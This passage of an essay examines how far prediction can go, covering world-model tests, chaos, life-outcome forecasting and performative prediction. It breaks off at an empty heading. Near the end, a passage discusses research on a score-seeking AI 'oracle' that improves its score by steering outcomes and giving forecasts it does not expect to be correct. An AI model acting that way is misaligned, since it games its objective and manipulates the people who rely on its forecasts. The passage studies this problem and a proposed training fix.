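AI researchers often judge world models by their usefulness too. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends training an agent with the model and seeing how well the agent performs in the real world, but notes that this reveals little about why it fails. An agent that succeeds on familiar tasks may also fail on new ones. Several groups have therefore investigated whether systems trained only to predict also learn the structure that produced their data.

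In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in routes through Manhattan. They generated the routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each one as a list of directions. The researchers had a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but did not give it to the networks.

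Nearly all the turns that the networks predicted were legal, but this is a weak test. For example, in a variant of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one must be legal after the other. They checked how often the networks treated such routes alike. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

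| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Score for treating equivalent routes alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The team drew a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the team inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

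The results do not show that a system needs a coherent map to perform well. The network trained on random routes handled most detours despite its incoherent map. The network trained on shortest routes performed adequately on the rides it was trained for but was almost useless when one turn in ten changed, and its score for legal turns did not indicate this weakness.

In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation). The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

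force ∝ mass₁ × mass₂ ÷ distance²

The researchers trained the network further on a small sample of forces and had it predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits, a few examples should have been enough. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different, nonsensical formula. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

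They also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and developers have since released better models. The prompt also didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the original network failed because of how it was built. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

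With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The same kind of network could therefore learn either Kepler's model or Newton's.

Kepler's version predicted orbits more accurately over long periods because it was less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton's would do better in situations unlike the training data. Both models fit the orbits, so this is another case of underdetermination. Someone who wanted only to predict future positions should choose Kepler's version, which doesn't include forces.

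### Testing where nobody knows the structure

All these experiments relied on a known answer. The 2024 tests need a complete list of the possible states and the rules for moving between them. The researchers in the 2025 study had to specify the world model they were looking for. Liu and colleagues had to know which quantities to search for inside the network. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that such searches can suggest a sound world model when the network doesn't have one.

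Vafa hopes the tests will be useful more widely. He told MIT for *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that if a system does well where people know the true structure, they can have more faith in it where "we don't really know what the truth is". Parker calls this indirect testing. Her example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists need to test the model before any accident happens, so they test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will be accurate for the reactor.

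A labour market differs from Othello or Newtonian orbits much more than hills differ from flat ground. A system that recovered Newton's law would show that its training method can find a simple hidden structure when one exists. This would be relevant to an unsolved problem in chemistry, which probably has such a structure. It would be much weaker evidence about a labour market, where the rules change and people disagree about which facts define its state.

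The failures are more informative, because one clear case is enough to show that near-perfect prediction on familiar data doesn't guarantee that a model will work on new tasks. There is no reason to expect that guarantee in subjects where models are harder to check.

Part of the taxi test could still work without a complete map. Researchers would only need two descriptions that should lead to the same prediction. For instance, they could give a system the facts of a legal dispute in two different orders and compare its forecasts of the verdict. If the order doesn't matter to the case and the forecasts differ widely, at least one is wrong, and the researchers would know this before a court ruled. If the forecasts agree, both could still be wrong.

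## Chance, chaos and missing information

A forecast of a court's verdict can be wrong because the model behind it is bad, because the forecaster lacks a fact (such as what a witness will say), or because chance partly decides the result. A better model cannot supply missing facts or remove chance, so the argument for a human-level cap depends on how much error comes from each source.

### Learning error and irreducible error

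Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error in predictions about people into two parts. Imagine all the pupils who look identical in a school's records. Their exam marks still differ, and the best prediction for all of them is the group's average mark. The spread of marks around that average is the irreducible error. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the group's true average. When we square the errors, the two parts add up:

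average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose half of these pupils score 60 and half score 80. The best prediction is 70, which is always wrong by 10, so the irreducible error is 10² = 100. A model trained on too few pupils might predict 75, which is wrong by 15 for half the pupils and by 5 for the other half. Its total error is the average of 15² and 5², which is 125. This is the irreducible error of 100 plus a learning error of 25, the square of the difference between 75 and 70.

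Researchers often report a model's performance as R², which compares the model with someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error of always predicting the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse. Suppose predicting the whole school's average for every pupil gives a squared error of 200, and the model's squared error is 125 in every group. Its R² is then 1 − 125/200, or 0.375. The best possible model using the same records would score 0.5.

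More data can mean records of more pupils or more facts about each pupil. Records of more pupils would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error at 100. More facts about each pupil could reduce the irreducible error, but they might increase the learning error, because fewer pupils would share any given set of facts. Forty yes-or-no questions have about a trillion possible sets of answers, more than the number of people who have ever lived.

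### Chaos

Irreducible error can exist even if nothing happens by chance. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecaster whose measurements are slightly wrong soon can't predict the system's state accurately.

The research group AI Impacts demonstrates this with an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, which have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart. Compare two balls that set off in the same direction along slightly different lines. Because the disks are curved, the balls strike at slightly different angles and leave in different directions, and the gap between them widens on the way to the next disk. If *R* is the radius and *L* the distance between disks, the gap grows at each bounce by a factor of at least:

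2*L* ÷ *R* = 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5

Twelve bounces multiply the gap by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk that the other misses. The forecaster already knows the rules of the game perfectly, so more reasoning would not improve the forecast.

Better measurement helps, but not by much:

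| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.7 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 12 |

Each measurement in the table is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, but extends the prediction by only about four bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on precision.

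AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the smallest possible error, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle alone would allow a much smaller error, but even an error a billion times smaller would add only about 13 predictable bounces.

A ceiling like this can still be well above human ability. Someone who judged the ball's position by eye, to the nearest millimetre, would lose track of it after about two bounces. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras might out-predict people at around eight. (Skilled players avoid the disks and keep the ball where they can control it, so a limit on prediction need not limit their scores in the same way.)

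The weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson report that atmospheric simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess from the location's climate records. So the averages of a chaotic system can remain predictable after its details have become unpredictable, although in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

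It is much less clear how far any of this applies to people. According to Heninger and Johnson, individual neurons and small networks of them can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atom-sized differences until they affect what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but have no proof comparable to the pinball calculation.

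### A model that is almost right

The pinball forecaster had the right equations and slightly wrong measurements. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, consider a forecaster whose equations are slightly wrong, a problem they call structural model error. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The forecaster measures the population as a share of the most fish the pond can hold, and predicts it from one week to the next with this rule:

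next week = 4 × this week × (1 − this week)

The true rule is a little more complicated, but over a single week the two never differ by more than half a percentage point. The table shows what happens if the pond starts exactly 30% full and the forecaster knows this:

| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 2% | 3% |
| 8 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |

Forecasters usually deal with chaos by giving probabilities. Frigg and colleagues tested this by running 1,024 possible starting populations, all close to the real one, forward under both rules. The true rule gave probabilities that remained a good guide to the actual population. The forecaster's rule gave similar probabilities at four weeks, but at eight weeks they hardly overlapped with the true ones, and the forecaster was confident about populations that did not occur. When the researchers repeated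 the test from 2,048 random starting points, the two sets of probabilities agreed at eight weeks in only about a quarter of cases.

Even the four-week forecasts were worse than they looked. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that used them to set the odds for bets on the pond. The gamblers knew nothing that the casino didn't, and they followed crude rules, such as betting a tenth of their money on every outcome that the model gave a chance between 1/16 and 1/8. The casino started each of 2,048 simulations with £1 million, usually went bankrupt within a few rounds, and never lasted longer than about 40.

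Philosophers disagree about how often this happens outside such examples. Frigg and colleagues think modellers should have to show that their model is structurally stable, meaning that a small change to its equations would change its behaviour only slightly. They admit they know of no rigorous proof that unstable models generally produce misleading probabilities. In the pond example, the two sets of probabilities become more alike again by week 16.

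The group calls the damage the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect in chaos theory. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) challenges the analogy, arguing that a true counterpart would need a precise definition with properties that match those of chaos. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit how well it can forecast probabilities. The pond shows that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, but not that such errors usually do. Weather models are useful for several days even though they all simplify the atmosphere.

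In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, the pond forecaster's extra error is learning error, because someone who discovered the true rule would avoid it. Structural error is therefore a weak reason to expect AI to stay near human level, since a system better at finding the right equations would make better forecasts. In an open system, though, perhaps nobody will ever find exactly the right equations.

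### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Researchers have no equations for a human life, so they have looked for the limits of prediction by experiment. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020). It used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Social scientists had interviewed each family when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

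The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams trained their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the rest for scoring.

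The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula did almost as well using the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

The low R² scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with each other because some events were much rarer than others, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out. About 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, while 21% of carers had lost a job. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family would give a Brier score of about 0.056, while predicting a 21% chance of job loss for every carer would give 0.166. A model with an R² of 0.05 would lower the first score by only 0.003 and the second by 0.008.

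The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, especially those whose children had unusually high or low grades. This suggests the data lacked something important about those families, although the teams' methods could also have shared a weakness.

### What the data had missed

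To find out what was missing, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted. The researcher leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

Some of the causes came too late to be in the data. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy early childhood, but after the last interview used for prediction, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles, who attended an online school, moved his lessons to the basement for one term and played video games there. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

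In other cases, the information existed but the survey had not collected it. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and Lola's grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Another girl, Hennessey, had chosen the lowest survey option for how close she felt to her mother, "not very close". They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model could not distinguish Hennessey from children with much milder problems at home, and it predicted an average of 2.71 when hers was 1.25.

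These explanations come from families who already knew the outcome, and hindsight can make an event look more decisive than it was. Many children who lose a parent stay in school. Still, the interviews make it plausible that different facts matter in different lives. The researchers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

### Hundreds of outcomes

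The Challenge's six outcomes may have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, used some of the data to choose the best, and tested it on held-out families. On the outcomes also used in the Challenge, this automated procedure did about as well as the winning teams.

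The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everybody. The chosen models' median gain in R² over a formula that used only the most useful variable was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

Some outcomes were much more predictable than others:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
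|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median for outcomes about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median for outcomes about the child only | 0.02 |

Height was one of the few outcomes for which the complex models seemed to have an advantage over the one-variable formula, with a gain of about 0.3. But that formula used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, it did almost as well as the best complex model.

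The study's results apply to standard techniques from established software libraries, with at most 50 variables per model. Cantrell and colleagues did not test tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which developers train in advance on many tables of data so that they can make predictions from a new one. They also did not test language models given written life histories, or transformers trained on sequences of life events, and they call the performance of the newer methods an open question. The models had data on only about 2,100 families, because the researchers set aside half the sample for a later check. The study also made predictions six years ahead, while many social services need forecasts for only the next few weeks or months.

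### Who will have a child?

A Dutch competition tested some of these newer methods on far more people. In it, 147 researchers used information from 2020 and earlier to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*).

One version of the task used government registers covering work, income, housing, education and family ties, with training data on about 4 million people. The other used a survey that also asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children. That version had known outcomes for only 987 people in the training set and 395 in the test set.

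The organisers scored the models from 0 to 1 using F1, which is high only if a model identifies most of the people who have a child and seldom includes anyone else by mistake. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. The survey model was right 91% of the time when it predicted a child, but it found only 66% of the people who had one.

The scores aren't directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. After the organisers corrected for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the register model's. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model again did no better.

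The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. Thousands of facts about a person's job, home and relatives did not make up for the lack of this information. A formula using only the answers to these questions scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models scored no higher. When the organisers retrained two leading models without these answers, performance fell sharply.

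Training the register model on more people would not have helped much, since it had nearly stopped improving by about 100,000 cases. More elaborate methods didn't help either. A transformer trained on life histories and a specially trained language model both scored 0.57, slightly less than a conventional method based on decision trees. But the competition took place in 2024, and current language models are much more capable.

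Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a model could do if it knew everyone's age, partnership status and intentions, and people always acted on those intentions. They simulated the chance involved in conceiving, carrying a pregnancy to birth and avoiding an unwanted pregnancy. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below 0.86.

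This ceiling depends on what the researchers counted as chance. Some differences in fertility that they treated as random may have genetic or environmental causes that a model could learn. But they left out chance events in people's careers and relationships, and assumed that nobody changes their mind about having children. The true ceiling for predictions based on information from 2020 could therefore be higher or lower.

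### Can anyone know that the ceiling has been reached?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling life outcomes unpredictable on evidence like this. Error is irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has, and new information can make seemingly random outcomes predictable. They reserve "aleatoric" for randomness that would remain whatever anyone knew. All other error comes from missing facts, poor measurements or a poor model, and could in theory be eliminated. When a prediction fails, nobody can tell whether randomness or one of these other causes was responsible, so researchers could reach the limit of accuracy without knowing it.

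The Dutch results support them. Much of the variation in who had children would have looked like chance to someone who had only the registers, but people's stated plans predicted some of it. A more detailed survey could also have recorded Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights with her mother.

In 1969, researchers asked British 11-year-olds to write a short essay imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a language model to turn the essays into numbers, then trained other models to predict how much education the writers would have completed by age 33. Facts about family background, similar to those in the Challenge's simple formula, gave an R² of 0.18. The essays alone gave 0.26, and a combination of essays, teachers' ratings and genetic data gave 0.38. Changing the information given to the models therefore roughly doubled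 how well they predicted the same people's education.

Wolfram's best model still left 62% of the variation unexplained. Yan and Rahal's argument shows only that some of that variation might be predictable. They accept that some outcomes may be truly random and some data impossible to collect. They also note that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now, because less can happen before it. A detailed medical record might have shown that Bella's father was at risk when she was 9, but it is hard to imagine a record from that time that would have revealed Charles's term in the basement.

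Other researchers are more optimistic about measuring the limits. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review methods for estimating the highest accuracy that anyone could achieve. They argue that comparing this ceiling with an algorithm's current performance shows how much room there is for progress, and so whether the algorithm is worth improving.

This is reasonable when researchers understand what produces the uncertainty. The pinball ceiling follows from geometry and the size of the measurement error, and the Dutch one from medical knowledge about conception. No comparable theory exists for school grades or evictions. The failure of 160 teams to predict them accurately is good evidence about the limits of the data and methods they used, but much weaker evidence that no data or method could do better.

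The second premise of the argument about AI is therefore true in a limited form. A fixed body of information limits how well any forecaster can score on average, however intelligent. But none of these studies shows that people are already near that limit, because the studies compared models with simple formulas and not with human forecasters. An AI system restricted to the variables in the October 2026 study might do little better than the models tested there. A system that could talk to each family every month would have a different task, with less irreducible error.

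## Predictions that change what they predict

A system that talked to families every month could also change what happened to them. If it warned a mother that her son was likely to fail his exams, she might hire a tutor, and he might pass. Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect makes accurate economic forecasting impossible. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome, and so invalidates itself (summarised in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). If Morgenstern was right, more intelligence would not remove the problem, which would strongly support the second premise of the argument about AI.

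### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this kind of pessimism in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public forecast could account for its own influence and still come true.

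Suppose people are more likely to vote if they expect others to, so that turnout depends on the published forecast:

turnout = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast

Suppose that when a turnout forecast is published, turnout becomes 20% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 60% then produces a turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 20% produces 30%. A correct forecast has to equal the turnout it produces. Solving forecast = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast gives 0.4, so a forecast of 40% will be correct.

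Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to explain why this works for many other formulas. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the turnout up the side, both from 0 to 100%. Forecast and turnout are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve showing how turnout responds to the forecast must start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it. The only requirement is that the curve is continuous, meaning turnout doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. The curve then has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

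Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a correct public forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know the whole response to a forecast, including how many people will believe it. Suppose half the voters in the example distrust pollsters and expect a turnout of 60% whatever anyone publishes. The formula becomes 0.35 + 0.25 × forecast, and the correct forecast rises from 40% to about 47%.

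Even the direction of the response can be uncertain. Voters might support the party that is ahead in the polls (a bandwagon effect) or sympathise with one that is behind (an underdog effect). The survey experiment *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published studies differ on how strong each effect is.

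Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of an economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When no forecast is right, or two are

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics of the 1954 proofs think they rarely apply because continuity is an unrealistic assumption. Jumps are common where people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the level of predicted risk that triggers extra help.

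A jump can leave no correct forecast. Suppose health officials vaccinate a town if the published chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and the vaccine always works. If the published chance is 50% or lower, they do nothing and the outbreak always happens. A forecast of 80% is wrong because it prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 10% is wrong because the outbreak is then certain. The best available forecast is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, the same score a forecaster with no information would get by saying 50%. A colleague who saw the forecast before publication could still predict the outcome perfectly, as long as they kept their prediction private.

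The bank described earlier has the opposite problem. Suppose depositors run on it in 5% of years if forecasters call a run unlikely, and in 95% of years if they call one likely. A published forecast of either 5% or 95% would be correct, with an average Brier score of 0.0475. Accuracy therefore gives the forecaster no reason to choose 5% over 95%, even though depositors would be better off with the lower forecast.

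If the lower figure is 10% instead of 5%, a forecast of 10% is still correct, but its average score is 0.09 because the quieter years are harder to predict. A forecaster who cared only about the score would announce a 95% chance and cause runs in nearly every year.

Palacio-Vera traces the difference between such cases to two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, if enough people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, their belief can make a public forecast come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

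### Models that change their own data

The 1954 papers were about a single forecast of a price or a vote. An AI system may make separate predictions for millions of people, and its developers may later retrain it on data that those predictions have changed. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues proposed a general way to describe this feedback.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the bank charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk, more of them may default. Other customers may change their payment patterns to look safer. The bank's next set of data therefore depends on the model it used.

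A distribution map is a function that describes this dependence. For every model *m* that the bank could use, it gives the data *D(m)* that the bank would then observe. Two different standards for a good model follow:

- *m* is stable if no other model has a lower error on *D(m)*.
- *m* is optimal if no other model *n* has a lower error on its own data, *D(n)*, than *m* has on *D(m)*.

In the turnout example, the stable forecast and the optimal forecast are far apart. Suppose the forecaster announces the chance that each resident will vote, and we compute the Brier score over all residents, where lower is better. If the forecaster announces 40%, then 40% of residents vote, and no other number would have fitted them better. This forecast is stable and scores 0.24. If the forecaster announces 0%, only 20% vote. The forecast is completely wrong about those residents but exactly right about the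 other 80%, so it scores 0.20. In general the score is 0.2 + 0.1 × forecast, so the optimal forecast is 0%, which also produces the lowest turnout.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce error in such a setting. A forecaster can learn, which means fitting current conditions better, or steer, which means changing conditions so that they are easier to predict. A forecast of 0% fits the residents who responded to the 40% forecast poorly, and would score 0.40 on them. It gets a better score only because announcing it changes how many people vote.

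A bank can check whether its model is stable by testing whether another model would fit the resulting data better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because the bank would need to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them. A forecaster who had always announced a 5% chance of a bank run would see nothing in the records to suggest that announcing 95% would also have been accurate.

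### Does retraining settle down?

Developers commonly retrain models when the data changes. In the turnout example, retraining means publishing the last result as the next forecast. The table compares that example with a road where drivers react to the forecast more strongly than voters do, and in the opposite direction. The share of drivers who take the road is 1.25 − 1.5 × forecast, with results below 0 counted as 0 and those above 1 as 1.

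| Round | Turnout forecast | Road forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 45% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 42.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 100% |
| 6 | 41% | 0% |

The turnout forecasts approach 40%, and their error halves each time. The road example also has a correct forecast, 50%, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it until they alternate between 100% and 0%.

Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

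sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model changes a little. Smoothness limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, which determines where retraining moves the model. Curvature is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and the proof requires some curvature everywhere. After each round of retraining, the model's distance from the stable model is at most this ratio times its previous distance. For a squared error, smoothness and curvature cancel, so the ratio equals the sensitivity, which is 0.5 for turnout and 1.5 for the road.

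Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when the ratio exceeds 1, no fast general method for finding an approximately stable model exists unless one also exists for finding Nash equilibria in games, a well-known hard problem. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone.) Finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even if the ratio is only slightly above 1, the error is squared error and the data shift linearly as the model changes. They also proved that any method that learns about the problem only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

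These results concern the hardest cases of models with many adjustable numbers. Finding an accurate forecast for the road is not difficult, because a forecaster could publish 60%, see that too few drivers came, publish 40%, see that too many came, and keep narrowing the range.

Farina and Perdomo showed in November 2026 that developers can avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models. The developers run a standard learning algorithm, keep the models it produces along the way, and pick one at random for each prediction. The algorithm must be "no-regret", meaning that in the long run its average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The mixture is then approximately stable however people respond, and gets closer to stable the longer the algorithm runs.

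### Choosing the outcome

Random choices can also produce calibrated forecasts in cases like the outbreak. Suppose the officials' forecaster tosses a coin each time to decide whether to announce 50% or 50.1%. There will be an outbreak about half the time, so the forecasts look well calibrated to anyone who ignores the difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always do something like this and get as close to calibration as they like, however people respond to the forecasts.

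He also showed that well-calibrated forecasts can be inaccurate. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. Choosing by coin toss between 50% and a slightly higher number gives almost perfect calibration but a Brier score of about 0.25, which is about the worst possible here. Announcing 0% makes the true chance 1%, and announcing 100% makes it 99%. Both forecasts give a Brier score of 0.01, so the forecaster can be extremely accurate with either one, and the choice between them largely determines whether the event happens.

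This matters for AI systems trained to make accurate predictions. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers an "oracle", an AI system that seeks the best possible score and can influence the world through its answers. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an essay about the same problem, explains that such a system can improve its score both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. It may therefore give an answer it does not expect to be correct, like the forecast of 0% turnout. Treutlein and Hudson propose training the system as if its answers had no effect on the outcome. This leads it towards forecasts that come true, which would be 40% in the turnout example. But in the bank example two forecasts come true, and the training could still lead to either.

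### People who change when experts classify them

In all these examples, the answer changes while the question stays the same. The philosopher Ian Hacking described cases where the categories change too. In *Kinds of People* (2006), he called this the looping effect. Experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification.

One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. After a few sensational cases around 1970, some psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and a growing number of unhappy people developed the symptoms. At first a patient typically had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the larger numbers to the standard symptoms, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more personalities. When psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder, they stopped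 expecting entirely separate personalities, and patients stopped having them. Hacking stressed that a name alone could not have caused this. Clinics, conferences, training weekends and television talk shows all contributed.

A model trained on every patient from 1972 would have been badly wrong about those of 1982. But instability alone need not make a model fail. Laimann's *Capricious Kinds* reports that Hacking's critics found similar instability in standard examples of natural kinds. She argues that the real problem is that people in these groups are "capricious", meaning they behave in unexpected ways that existing theory can't explain. If she is right, a better theory of how patients and therapists influence each other might predict some of the changes.

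The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of policy models in 1976. Governments were using patterns in past data to predict the effects of new policies, but those patterns depended on what people expected the government to do. For example, suppose unemployment depends on whether inflation surprises people:

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people have always expected 2% inflation, the past data will fit a simpler rule, unemployment = 7% − 0.5 × inflation. A government that relies on this rule will predict that raising inflation permanently to 6% will cut unemployment from 6% to 4%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%, and the government is left with higher inflation and no lasting drop in unemployment.

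The simpler rule could be almost perfectly accurate until the government acts on it. The networks trained on shortest taxi routes had the same weakness. A model that includes expectations would give the right answer when the government acts. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people expect whatever the model predicts. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* traces this approach to a 1961 paper by John Muth that built on the 1954 proofs, and notes the irony that both Modigliani and Simon had a low opinion of the approach.

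### Predicting someone who is predicting you

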